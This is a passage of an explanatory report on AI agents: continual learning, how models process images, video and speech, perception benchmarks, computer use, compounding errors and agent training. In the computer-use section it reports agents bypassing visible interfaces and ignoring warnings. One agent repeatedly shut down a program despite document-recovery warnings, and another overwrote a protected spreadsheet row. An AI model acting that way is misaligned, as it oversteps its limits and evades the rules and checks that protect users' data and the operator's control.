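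Others in the field disagree with him. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, sided with Patel in late 2025, according to Transformer. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. They argue in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that the world is far more complicated than any agent, so an agent's picture of it will always be approximate and need constant updating. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, took the opposite view. In a passage that Transformer quotes, he called continual learning a "nerd snipe", meaning an irresistible puzzle that distracts researchers, and expected larger systems to produce the same result without it.

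These opinions alone are weak evidence. Amodei's company sells models with fixed weights, and Sutton and Javed's company aims to replace such models. They may also have different goals in mind. A model could earn trillions of dollars by doing tasks for people who keep their jobs, which would fit Amodei's claim about revenue without meeting Patel's test of an employee.

### Four posts

Patel's argument fares very differently from one post to another.

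A company that hires a contractor to build an online shop in six weeks is paying for skills the contractor already has. The contractor has to learn what the client wants, but most of that is in the brief, the existing website and a few weeks of messages. An agent could keep all of this in its context window or notes. If it failed, it would probably be because it did poor work or couldn't use the software. Patel's argument is weak here, though clients often rehire a contractor who already knows their business.

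The argument that a job requires learning on the job is also weak for a call-centre post that somebody new fills every few months. The employer has had to organise the work so that a beginner can do it after brief training, with scripts, a database of answers and a supervisor for difficult calls. The call centre keeps running even though workers take whatever else they learn with them when they leave. An agent that learned nothing would therefore be at little disadvantage, and one useful correction in a shared file could help every copy of it. The argument is stronger for the supervisor, because beginners may rely on an experienced one to cope.

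The strongest example for Patel's argument is an executive assistant who has worked for the same director for ten years. The assistant knows which callers to put through, which colleagues not to seat together, and when the director's "maybe" means no. Much of this was never written down. Feedback is rare and often indirect, and the right answer changes as people join, leave and fall out. An agent could read ten years of emails and calendar entries in minutes and start with more knowledge than any new assistant. But it would not find the reasons for decisions made in conversation, and it would have to keep learning from hints. Data from other offices would not help much either, because they have different directors.

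Patel's example, the video editor, falls between these extremes. Amodei thinks a sufficiently capable AI could study the podcast's earlier episodes, the history of edits and viewers' comments, and question Patel and his staff. That would teach it much of what an editor learns in six months, because finished episodes and audience reactions are on record. But it might not learn why a particular pause works, which an editor may be unable to explain. In September 2026, Patel's team still had a human editor, according to a sponsor's message in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. The message said that when the editor posted a rough cut, an AI agent matched Patel's notes to the right moments in the transcript. An advertisement is poor evidence of how well the agent worked, but the division of labour fits Patel's claim that agents take over subtasks before they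 take over whole jobs.

The argument is therefore strong for jobs that people hold for years, in which they learn things specific to one employer, largely unwritten and slow to show results. A senior account manager or a school secretary might also qualify, like an executive assistant. The argument is weak for jobs in which a competent newcomer is useful within weeks. An estimate such as 25% of white-collar employment would require knowing how many jobs are of each kind, and many, like the accounts clerk's, combine the two.

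## Multimodality: how models take in images, video and sound, and what they miss

Multimodality is the ability to take in or produce images, video and sound as well as text. An agent can learn only from the information it receives, and some of that information isn't text. An executive assistant learns that the director's "maybe" means no by hearing how the director says it, and the accounts agent has to read a scanned invoice before it can correct a record. The complaint that agents aren't multimodal enough conflates three abilities: perceiving, reasoning about what was perceived, and producing.

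On the invoice, perceiving means reading the figure £4,310 off the scan, and reasoning means working out that this is £400 more than the order. Producing means making something such as a slide, a video clip or a spoken reply. Developers often put this third ability in a separate model. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) lists Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which makes 15-second video clips, and Genie 4, which generates interactive scenes, alongside the Gemini 4 models meant for office work and coding. An agent can call these models as tools, much as it calls a search engine. But it then has to look at the clip and judge whether it is good, so perception matters for producing things too.

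### From pixels to tokens

A screenshot is a grid of coloured dots, and a language model works on a sequence of tokens. The usual conversion has four steps:

1. Software shrinks the image if it exceeds the model's size limit.
2. It cuts the image into small squares, called patches.
3. A vision encoder, which is a neural network trained on images, turns each patch into a list of numbers that reflects its contents and its surroundings.
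4. A smaller network converts these lists into the form in which the language model represents words. They then sit in the context window as image tokens, beside the text.

Patch sizes differ between models. Qwen3-VL, an openly available family of models from Alibaba, uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels and merges each block of four into one token, so a token covers 32 by 32 pixels. For a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels:

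- 1920 ÷ 32 = 60 tokens across
- 1080 ÷ 32 = 33.75, rounded to 34 tokens down
- 60 × 34 = 2,040 tokens

That is about as many tokens as a 1,500-word document. But if the letters on the screen are 8 pixels wide and the lines are 16 pixels apart, one image token covers eight letters from two lines.

Halving the width and height of the screenshot reduces it to 30 × 17 = 510 tokens, but it also shrinks a digit 12 pixels high to 6 pixels. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, so a row of black, white, black, white becomes two identical grey pixels. The small gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8 can disappear in the same way. The agent might then read £4,310 as £4,810, with nothing in its context window to show that the digit was doubtful.

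Limits on image size have risen. Claude Opus 4.7 accepts images up to 2,576 pixels on the long edge, more than three times the resolution of earlier Claude models, according to Roboflow's *Claude Opus 4.7 vs GPT-5.5*. That is enough for a full-screen capture but not for a large engineering drawing. An A1 sheet scanned at 300 dots per inch is about 9,900 pixels long, so it would have to shrink to about a quarter of its length. The text of a dimension printed 2.5 mm high would go from 30 pixels tall to fewer than eight.

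The agent can fix this by cropping one corner of the drawing and sending it as a new image, which keeps the small print at full size, but it has to know which corner to crop. *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a trade-off between a wide view and fine detail. In the paper's procedure, the model proposes areas to enlarge and refines its choice before it answers. This worked better than answering from the whole image, especially for aerial and satellite pictures, where the main difficulty is finding the right spot.

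Thinking for longer may not help a model much if it doesn't look at the image again. *Position* (2025) argues that models usually encode an image once, before reasoning in a text-like form that has lost much of the image's geometry. *AVTR* (2026) found that extra reasoning in text brought only marginal gains on hard visual tasks, as one would expect if the encoder had already lost the necessary detail.

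### Ten minutes of video

Models usually process a video as a series of still images, perhaps with a soundtrack. At one frame per second, ten minutes of video is 600 images. The table uses the same patch size as before. Qwen3-VL encodes frames two at a time, which halves the total.

| Frame size | Tokens per image | 600 frames, one by one | 600 frames, in pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1920 × 1080 | 2,040 | 1,224,000 | 612,000 |
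| 960 × 540 | 510 | 306,000 | 153,000 |
| 640 × 360 | 220 | 132,000 | 66,000 |

Ten minutes of video would overflow a context window of a million tokens if the frames were sent one by one at full size. An hour would fit at the smallest frame size, but text 12 pixels high on a shared screen would shrink to 4 pixels.

Ordinary video has at least 24 frames a second, so a model that samples one frame a second misses at least 23 of them. The chance that an event shorter than a second appears in a sampled frame equals its length in seconds, so a menu that is open for 0.4 seconds has a 40% chance. Two successive samples may show a cup on a table and then in pieces on the floor, without showing who knocked it over. The missing frames matter a great deal in video editing, where an editor may have to decide whether a pause should last 0.3 seconds or 0.6.

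A model can sample some parts of a video more densely than others, which is the equivalent of cropping an image. *Gemini 3.8 Flash has one major advantage over GPT-6 Astra* (Tom's Guide, September 2026) describes how Google's model moves along the timeline and chooses which frames, sections of audio or parts of the transcript to inspect. Google claims this uses up to 88% fewer tokens on long videos and improves results by about 7%.

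The same article reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, then the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, accept no video or audio, so a user or a harness has to extract frames and a transcript first. This workaround seems to reduce accuracy on long videos less than one might expect. Journal du Net's *Gemini 4* (October 2026) gives Google's figures for LVBench, a test of questions about long videos: 91.7% for Gemini 4 Argon, 87.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 83.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. Astra presumably worked from extracted frames, but still scored slightly above the 85.4% that Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* reports for a model built to take video.

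All these numbers come from Google, whose own model scored highest, and the table has no human score. Answering questions about long videos also depends heavily on finding the right passage, so a high score on LVBench is weak evidence that a model can judge a cut, as a video editor would need it to.

### Two ways of handling speech

In the older design, one program transcribes speech and passes the text to the language model. If the reply has to be spoken, another program reads it aloud. In the newer design, an audio encoder summarises short slices of the recording as lists of numbers and passes them directly to the model, as the vision encoder does for images.

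Transcription greatly compresses speech. Ten minutes of talk at 150 words a minute is about 2,000 text tokens, while the recording, at a typical 16,000 measurements a second, is 9.6 million numbers. People can also read, search and correct a transcript. But the transcribing program has to pick one version of each word. If a director mumbles something between "fifteen thousand" and "fifty thousand", the transcript contains one of them, and the language model can't detect that the speech was unclear. Most tone, hesitation and overlapping speech is lost too.

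PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* describes two products from October 2026 that take in speech directly. The payments company Block trained its model Dessa on recorded conversation and no text, and says the model can detect sarcasm and frustration and listen while it talks. Prism, made for call centres by the voice start-up Rime, drafts its replies as text so that the company can screen every word before a customer hears it.

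Prism's design suggests why transcripts will remain in use even if models get very good at processing audio directly. An employer may want a written record more than a model that can detect nonverbal sounds such as sighs. Block's description of an early version of its own product is not a test of how well these models interpret audio.

### Seeing without knowing

A model can do well on questions about pictures without seeing the pictures. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which a model scored 42.9% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, without being shown the images. It could work out or remember many answers from the wording. A test of sight therefore needs questions that knowledge does little to answer.

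Chen and colleagues consulted children's textbooks and tests of visual development to choose the basic skills that BabyVision tests. Its 388 questions fall into 22 types, such as following a line through a tangle, finding the one figure that differs, or counting stacked blocks. The researchers collected pictures from the internet and threw out those that contained much text or required cultural knowledge. Annotators then wrote the questions, and two experts had to agree on every answer.

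Adults got 94.1% right. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, got 49.7%, and it also scored well below six-year-olds in a pilot study. GPT-5.2 got 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 got 14.2%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. The table shows some of the results by type, in per cent.

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
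| Completing a flat pattern | 100 | 52.5 | 32.5 | 35.0 |
| Matching a figure to its shadow | 100 | 54.4 | 21.7 | 2.9 |
| Finding the figure that differs | 87.5 | 56.3 | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Connecting points along lines | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 | 8.8 |

Each type has only about 18 questions on average, so one question can change that type's score by five or six points. But the overall gap is far too large to be due to chance, and these models could answer questions too hard for most adults. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU.

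Models may struggle partly because they have to answer in words. People trace a line with a finger, but models lost track of a line where it crossed another in tests by Chen and colleagues. The researchers therefore made a second version of the test in which image and video generators draw the solution. Drawing helped with tracking lines and telling similar figures apart, but the generators were still unreliable.

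All of these models are now out of date. By June 2026, LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed a score of 68.5% for Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot reported the score itself, and nobody had verified it. If it is comparable with the earlier scores, the gap between the best model and adults shrank from 44 points to 26 in about five months, which would be very fast. The model would still get nearly a third of the questions wrong, compared with one in seventeen for adults.

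### Replacing the picture with words

BabyVision's questions require some reasoning as well as sight, so you can't tell from a wrong answer which of the two failed. Replacing the image with an accurate description separates them better. If the model then answers correctly, it probably failed to see the image correctly.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, separated perception from reasoning in abstract puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a hidden rule, which the solver has to apply to a new image. Researchers had usually taken failure on such puzzles as a sign of poor reasoning. Wang and colleagues had a model describe each image separately, so that no description could give away the rule, and then solve the puzzle using the descriptions. Models did much better this way than when they answered in a single step. When a strong model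 wrote the descriptions and a weak one did the reasoning, they did almost as well as the strong model working alone.

They also read the models' reasoning and attributed about 80% of failures to misperception. Better perception alone would probably fix a smaller share, because they assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong. If a model misread an image and would also have missed the rule, they counted only the misreading.

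In some runs of the experiment, the same model that had failed on the original puzzle wrote the descriptions, which seems more important than the 80%. It could evidently extract the information from the images when instructed to list objects, colours and shapes, but had not done so when it went straight for the answer. Some errors that look like poor vision therefore come from failing to extract details before answering, and a harness can help prevent those.

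Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, turned the idea into a general measurement. They took the questions that a model got wrong and tried two repairs:

- **Better sight.** A stronger model describes the image without knowing the question, and the original model tries again with that description.
- **Better reasoning.** The original model describes the image, and the stronger model answers from that description.

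Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong. Better sight would fix 45 of them and better reasoning would fix 30, including 20 that either would fix. The model's "perceptual headroom" is the share of failures that better sight fixes, 45%, and its "reasoning headroom" is the share that better reasoning fixes, 30%. Neither repair helps with the remaining 45 questions.

The method depends on descriptions that keep what matters in the image. To check this, Yang and colleagues compared each model's answers from the image with its answers from its own description. Average accuracy was only 0.1 to 3.4 points lower with the descriptions, so they kept nearly everything the models had got from the images, though that may be much less than a person would get.

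One study tested four open models on 17 benchmarks, using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna as the stronger models. Whether sight or reasoning was the weak point depended on the model as much as on the benchmark. On MME, a broad test of vision, both Qwen models gained more from better reasoning, while Gemma 3 gained far more from better sight. On MathVista, usually considered a test of mathematical reasoning, better sight fixed more failures than better reasoning for all four models.

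Comparisons between the two repairs somewhat favour the sight repair, because it had four chances to succeed and the reasoning repair had two. The sight repair counted as a success if the model was right with either the description alone or the description and the image, using either of the two stronger models. A model guessing at random among four options would "repair" 68% of failures with four chances and 44% with two. Real models don't guess at random, but a modest lead for the sight repair should still be given little weight.

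The study also found a reason visual perception has improved more slowly than reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised scores least on the tests where better perception would have fixed the most failures. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a model gets the same zero for misreading a digit as for reasoning badly about a digit it read correctly. Yang and colleagues got better results by also training the model to attend, in its weaker attempts, to the same parts of the image as in its best attempt.

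Tests of office work provide an unplanned comparison similar to this experiment, because some supply documents as text and others as images. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) includes OfficeQA Pro, a set of questions about old US Treasury bulletins. With the text already extracted, Claude Opus 5 scored 66.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 69.0%. Claude Fable 5 scored 57.9% when Databricks, which made the test, had it read the pages as images. The models and harnesses differ, so the gap of about ten points is only a rough measure of how much accuracy falls when models read from images. Even with the text already extracted, the models got roughly three answers in ten wrong.

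### What cropping and code add

An agent at work can usually enlarge part of an image or write a program to measure it. Anthropic ran several vision tests with and without such tools, and the tools often made a larger difference to the results than the change from one generation of models to the next.

| Test | What the model has to do | Model | Without tools | With tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
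| Chartography | Read values off specialised charts | Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% |
| | | Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| BenchCAD | Write code that rebuilds a machine part from pictures | Claude Opus 5 | 0.366 | 0.821 |
| | | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.437 | 0.843 |
| GDP.pdf | Answer professional questions about dense documents | Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | 85.5% |
| | | Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.4% | 85.1% |

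The tools were a cropping function and a workspace where the model could run code on the image file. The BenchCAD score is the volume shared by the model's part and the real one, divided by the total volume the two cover together, so a perfect copy scores 1. The GDP.pdf figure is the average share of grading criteria met, not the share of documents handled without error.

The same model can do very badly or quite well on Chartography, depending on whether it may crop and measure the images. The score with these tools is usually the relevant one for judging whether an agent could do a job, since an employer has no reason to withhold them. Anthropic adds that working on the image with code can be much cheaper than letting the model think for longer.

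Tools also let a model check its work. On BenchCAD, a model without tools has to write its program without seeing the result, whereas a model with tools can run the program, look at the part it produces and fix mistakes. Much of the gain may come from this checking. On GDP.pdf, tools made hardly any difference, so the remaining errors are probably not caused by print too small to read. The gain was in between on CharXiv, a test of reasoning about charts from scientific papers. Fable 5 scored 88.9% without tools and 93.5% with them, according to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, which copies figures from an earlier system card.

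A model can use code to work from an image it cannot view. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) describes a task in which the model had to rebuild a machine part from a drawing it could not view. It wrote its own program to extract the shapes from the pixels and rebuilt the part correctly several times. This method suits drawings with clean lines, but it would be much harder to use on a photograph of a building site.

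Companies don't always state which tools their models could use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports a BenchCAD score of 95.9% and compares it with Anthropic's with-tools scores, so Astra presumably had tools too. Google reports Chartography scores of 71.6% for Gemini 4 Argon, 71.0% for Astra and 66.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. These fall between Fable 5.1's scores with and without tools, and comparing them with either could be badly misleading.

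Particular skills can also appear suddenly. OpenAI tested how accurately its models transcribe the printed scores of string quartets, on a scale where 1 means no corrections are needed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 and GPT-6 Astra, the next flagship, scored 0.84. A firm that gave up on a task like this in the summer would have needed to try again in September to discover the improvement.

In early 2026, tools did not always make up for what models missed in images. Flecto's *Agentic-MME* (2026) summarises an April test of 418 real-world tasks in which models could transform images and look things up. People scored 93.8%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 56.3%, and no model exceeded 23.0% on the hardest level. A cropping tool helps only if the model can detect that it needs more detail and work out where to look next.

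### Work that depends on looking and listening

Many tests of office work barely involve perception. In November 2026, Google and the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced a benchmark called MKA. Google pointed out that agents can complete many existing tests from text alone, as IT之家's *谷歌联合 Artificial Analysis 推出 MKA 基准测试* reported. MKA has 200 tasks from 83 occupations, with files such as blueprints and circuit diagrams. Each task would take an experienced professional three to eight hours and is graded on about 70 yes-or-no checks, a quarter of them on visual design. Google announced that its Gemini 4 Carbon came second, at about a sixth of the winner's cost per task. The ranking doesn't show how much of the work was right, but a test like MKA is much better suited to measuring how well agents handle visual work than one they could pass from text alone.

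The complaint that models perceive poorly is largely out of date for the accounts clerk's work. Invoices and statements are mostly printed text in familiar layouts, and the results on dense documents suggest that current models read them well. Models can still misread a digit in a faint or badly shrunken scan, so the agent should crop the scan to the total and compare it with the sum of the lines.

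How well models read technical drawings is harder to judge, because published tests lag behind model releases. *AECV-Bench* (2026) tested models on architectural and engineering drawings in January. *AI Accuracy on Text, Tables and Drawings*, a page by octonomy, which sells AI for technical documents, gives a mean accuracy of 0.39 on door symbols. The models tested included Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Finding the doors on a plan is a visual task, and a builder who orders doors from the plan needs to find all of them.

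*DrawingVQA* (2026) separates perception from professional knowledge. GPT-4o had come close to 90% on construction certification exams, but it answered only 48.9% of questions about real construction drawings correctly. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the figure is weak evidence about today's models, but employers still can't take a good exam result as proof that a model can read a plan. Today's models rebuild single parts well when they have tools. Weak perception is still a reasonable worry when a model has to follow one pipe across 30 sheets, with symbols that vary from firm to firm.

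An agent can check a slide's layout by rendering it and looking for faults, such as a caption that overlaps a chart. Current models can find small things on a screen, which computer use also requires. Deciding whether the slide looks right also takes taste, and progress there has been uneven. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of long office projects, Claude Fable 5.1 was rated higher than Claude Opus 5 for the quality of its analysis (2025 against 1980) but lower for presentation (1495 against 1572).

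The criticism remains strong for video editing. An agent can find the passage where a guest mentions a subject, often from the transcript alone. But choosing the exact frame for a cut depends on breath, expression and rhythm, and a model that sees one frame a second misses most of that. Sampling a few seconds more densely is feasible, since 3 seconds at 25 frames a second is only 75 images. So the technical obstacle could be quite small, but that doesn't show that a model would judge the cut well. The Remote Labor Index, a test based on paid freelance work, includes video projects as well as design and CAD.

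Models that accept video and sound can follow a recorded meeting. Other models can work well from a transcript and a few screenshots if people spoke clearly and one at a time. Taking part in a live meeting is much harder. The agent has to connect "this number here" with what is on the shared screen at that moment, tell the speakers apart, and notice that the finance director has gone quiet. It has to do all this within a second or two, which leaves little time to crop images and write code.

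## Computer use: how an agent operates software

An agent that reads a screenshot correctly still has to act on it. Computer use means operating software as a person does, through the screen, mouse and keyboard. It is one of several ways to automate office tasks such as entering a hotel bill in an expense system.

| Method | How it enters the bill | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct interface (API) | The agent sends the amount in a format that the software's maker has published | The maker may offer no interface, or leave this function out of it |
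| Code | The agent writes a short program that adds the bill to a file | The data may be on a server that the program can't reach |
| Scripted automation | A script written by a person repeats the same clicks for every claim | The script breaks when the form changes or a claim is unusual |
| Computer use | The agent looks at the form, clicks and types | It is slow, and the agent may click in the wrong place |

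Offices used scripts of this kind, known as robotic process automation, long before language models. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) excludes these scripts unless they include an agent that learns. A script is cheap and fast when every claim looks the same. Computer use doesn't require the software maker's cooperation, so in principle it works with any program a person can use.

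### One expense claim, click by click

XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, includes a travel claim that the agent has to submit through an old reimbursement portal called ExpenseFlow. Suppose the agent has found a hotel receipt for $214.60 and now has to enter the amount:

1. The harness takes a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels and adds it to the context window.
2. The model interprets the picture, which shows a half-completed form with an empty box labelled "Amount".
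3. It chooses an action, which is to click on that box.
4. It grounds the action, meaning that it finds the exact place on the screen that the action refers to. The agent in *CUA-Master* (2026) gives positions on a scale from 0 to 1000 in each direction, whatever the size of the screen. Here the model might output (620, 450).
5. The harness converts this into pixels (0.620 × 1920 ≈ 1,190 across and 0.450 × 1080 = 486 down) and clicks there.
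6. After a short pause, the harness takes a new screenshot.
7. The model checks that the cursor is in the right box. If it is, the model types the amount, and otherwise it tries again.

The whole claim takes many more rounds. The agent has to look up the account code in the firm's guide, search email for receipts, compare them with card charges, and copy the employee's details from an earlier claim. A new email may change the claim while the agent is working. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the employee.

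Small grounding errors matter because controls are close together. If the boxes on the form are 40 pixels apart, a click that is 20 pixels off-center, or about 2% of the screen's height, can land in the next box. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% without tools on the grounding test ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agent also sees nothing between screenshots. In one *OSWORLD 2.0* task, a pop-up keeps moving across a travel-booking page. People close it easily, but the model finds the close button in a screenshot and the pop-up has moved by the time it clicks. Most office forms stay still, so this is a much smaller problem for an expense claim than for a live meeting.

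### Reading the controls instead of the picture

An agent can often avoid grounding by using a program's accessibility tree, a structure in which many programs describe their controls to assistive technologies, such as screen readers for blind people. For the expense form, the tree might list an empty, editable text box named "Amount". The agent can fill in that box by referring to its entry in the tree, without working out where the box is on the screen.

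*Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this fails. A program's developers decide what to include, so a chart the program draws itself may have no entry, and a long list may omit rows that aren't visible. Several controls may have the same name. The system can also confirm that it delivered a click without confirming that the click did anything.

Their interface, HCU, therefore finds each control again just before acting on it, and cancels the action if the control has disappeared or changed. After acting, it returns a list of what changed, so the agent often doesn't need another screenshot.

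HCU also accepts several actions in one batch. The agent could enter the amount, tick a box to confirm that the receipt is attached, wait until the tick appears, and move to the next page. If any step fails, HCU stops the batch. Batching can save a lot of time because the model doesn't have to process its context again for every click. Claude Opus 4.8 needed an average of 103 rounds per *OSWORLD 2.0* task with batching and about 190 without it. But without safeguards like HCU's, an agent that batches its actions may act on a screen that has already changed.

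### Combining code with the screen

Agents that can also write code don't have to do everything by clicking. Adding up 40 receipts takes a few lines of code but a long series of clicks, and *HybridCUA* (2026) notes that long click sequences raise the risk of one error leading to others. Many agents therefore use code for files and data, and the screen for whatever code can't reach.

A model doesn't automatically know when to use code and when to use the screen. In *OS-Helix*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave a code tool to a model that had been operating desktop programs through the screen alone, and its success rate fell from about 34% to about 32%. Models can learn to combine the two in training, and *UltraCUA* (2025) was an early attempt at this. Written instructions also help. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a saved skill explaining their tools, the share of calls that HCU rejected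 as malformed fell from 17.4% to 1.4%.

Models also differ in how much they use each method. On *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, direct interfaces and files, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between those methods and the screen. The two approaches led to different mistakes. In a purchasing task, for example, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row, while Claude Opus 4.7 left the row intact but missed an approval in the team chat.

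### Whether an agent needs the screen at all

Weak computer use might hardly matter if most software offered a direct interface. Wang and colleagues tested something close to this by removing GPT-5.4's screenshots and mouse, leaving it with code and the accessibility tree. On the original OSWorld, a test of short desktop tasks, it scored 66.1% without screenshots and the mouse and 65.6% with them, a difference within the normal variation between runs. But it needed 12% more steps without them.

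This is good evidence that an agent can do many routine tasks without looking at the screen, but weaker evidence about whole jobs, because the test used programs whose controls the accessibility tree describes well enough. Without screenshots or a usable tree, an agent cannot operate a program that offers no direct interface. An accounts clerk's only such program may be one supplier's old ordering portal, but a person would still have to place the orders there.

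Some work, such as checking a slide's layout, is visual. There is also reason to keep agents on the screen when a shortcut exists, because a form may require a confirmation or show a warning that the shortcut skips. *OSWORLD 2.0* examined 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that the agent bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks. In one case, an agent repeatedly shut down an office program and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. A well-designed direct interface would enforce the firm's rules itself, but an agent that reads data out of a program's internals can bypass them.

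Direct interfaces therefore reduce the need for computer use but do not eliminate it. How much an employer needs computer use depends on which program in the job is hardest to access through a direct interface.

### Small errors in long tasks

If a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one failure ruins the task, the probability of completing it is pⁿ. The table uses n = 30, roughly the average for a task in the original OSWorld, and n = 318, the average number of tool calls Claude Opus 4.7 made per *OSWORLD 2.0* task when it took one action at a time.

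| Chance that each step succeeds | 30 steps | 318 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 74% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 73% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% |

An agent that makes one mistake in a hundred steps looks fairly dependable on short tasks but almost never finishes a long one. If it makes only one mistake in a thousand steps, it finishes the long task nearly three times out of four. This effect, called compounding error, explains how a modest improvement in accuracy at each step could make an agent suddenly seem useful.

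Some direct evidence supports the formula. In *ChainWorld*, Siu, Sharma and colleagues (2026) joined short OSWorld tasks into 347 chains of two, three or four. GPT-5.5 completed 63% of the individual tasks when given them one at a time. If each task succeeded independently, it would complete 40% of the chains of two, 25% of the chains of three and 16% of the chains of four, or about 27% overall with equal numbers of each. It completed 31%, plus or minus five points. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three formulas on 10,664 runs and found that this kind of steady decay fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, success stayed high up to a certain length and then dropped.

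### Why the formula is only rough

Agents can recover from mistakes, and this can help as much as making fewer of them. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and its chance of completing 318 steps rises from 4% to 73%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the testing organisation METR, found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes than an older version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat them. Models still have a lot of room for improvement, since those in *OSWORLD 2.0* spent less than 7% of their effort on recovery and repair.

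Many steps also don't matter. An agent that scrolls too far can fix it with one more scroll, and waiting alone made up 14% of actions in *OSWORLD 2.0*. But clicking "Submit" with the wrong amount in the form may be impossible to undo.

Errors also cluster in certain tasks. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its tasks and 95% on the other half, perhaps because those use an unfamiliar program. It would complete 59% of 30-step tasks. Fitting a single value of p to that result gives a predicted completion rate of 0.4% for 318-step tasks, but the agent would actually complete 36%, nearly all of them in the familiar programs.

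This kind of mixture has complicated a debate about how agents fail. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that this length works like a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance on a one-hour task would have a 25% chance on a two-hour task. The agent should then succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time, but METR found that the tasks had to be a quarter to a sixth as long. Ord later concluded that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on.

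Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this doesn't follow. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the risk within each task stays constant or rises. Running the same task several times helps to distinguish the effect of this mixture from a falling risk within each task. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which repeated runs of a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. An agent's success therefore depends much more on which task it gets than on luck at each step. Zhao's own analysis found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model.

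Errors that cluster in one program are easier for an employer to manage than errors that occur at random, because a person can take over the tasks that use that program.

### How developers train these agents

Training usually starts with imitation. The model receives screenshots and instructions from recorded attempts by people or a stronger model, and learns to produce the action that came next. According to *UI-Mate* (2026), this stage teaches the model to give valid commands, match them to elements on the screen, and choose actions based on what it sees. But recordings of competent work contain few of the screens that follow a mistake. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) notes that agents trained by imitation often struggle with compounding errors and tasks that require recovery.

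Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, in which the agent practises on simulated desktops and earns a reward for completing the task. Yang and colleagues built their system in five steps:

1. Software opens a real file, such as a slide deck, in a suitable program on a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that developers can reset.
2. One agent explores the program without changing anything and proposes a realistic task.
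3. Another agent writes an automatic check of the finished work, mostly by inspecting files. The check has to give the untouched starting state a score of zero.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts the tasks with both the screen and code, and its successful attempts become examples to imitate.
5. The new model practises on live virtual machines, with the score from the check as its reward.

Imitation alone raised the success rate of their model with 27 billion weights by 35% relative to the starting model. Reinforcement learning raised it further, though at first it made the agent write more code and perform worse. A script contains many more tokens than a click, so scripts had too much influence on training. The researchers fixed this by counting each action once, however long it was.

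### Patel's three reasons for expecting slow progress

In his June 2025 essay, Patel bet against a forecast that agents would reliably do a person's taxes by the end of 2026. He gave three reasons to expect slow progress in computer use, but stressed that he was not an AI researcher.

Patel first argued that long tasks slow training, because an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, and that processing images adds to the cost. Developers have since removed much of the delay by running attempts in parallel. Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on attempts of more than 100 steps, with about 10,000 simulated environments running at once. If a task takes 40 minutes, 16 attempts take nearly 11 hours one after another but 40 minutes in parallel. Running them in parallel doesn't lower the total computing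 cost, so Patel was right about the cost.

Developers can also reward an agent before a task ends. *PRO-CUA* (2026) uses a model that scores individual steps, which suits computer use because clicks and keystrokes are separate actions. The agent then learns more from each attempt, as long as the scores are accurate.

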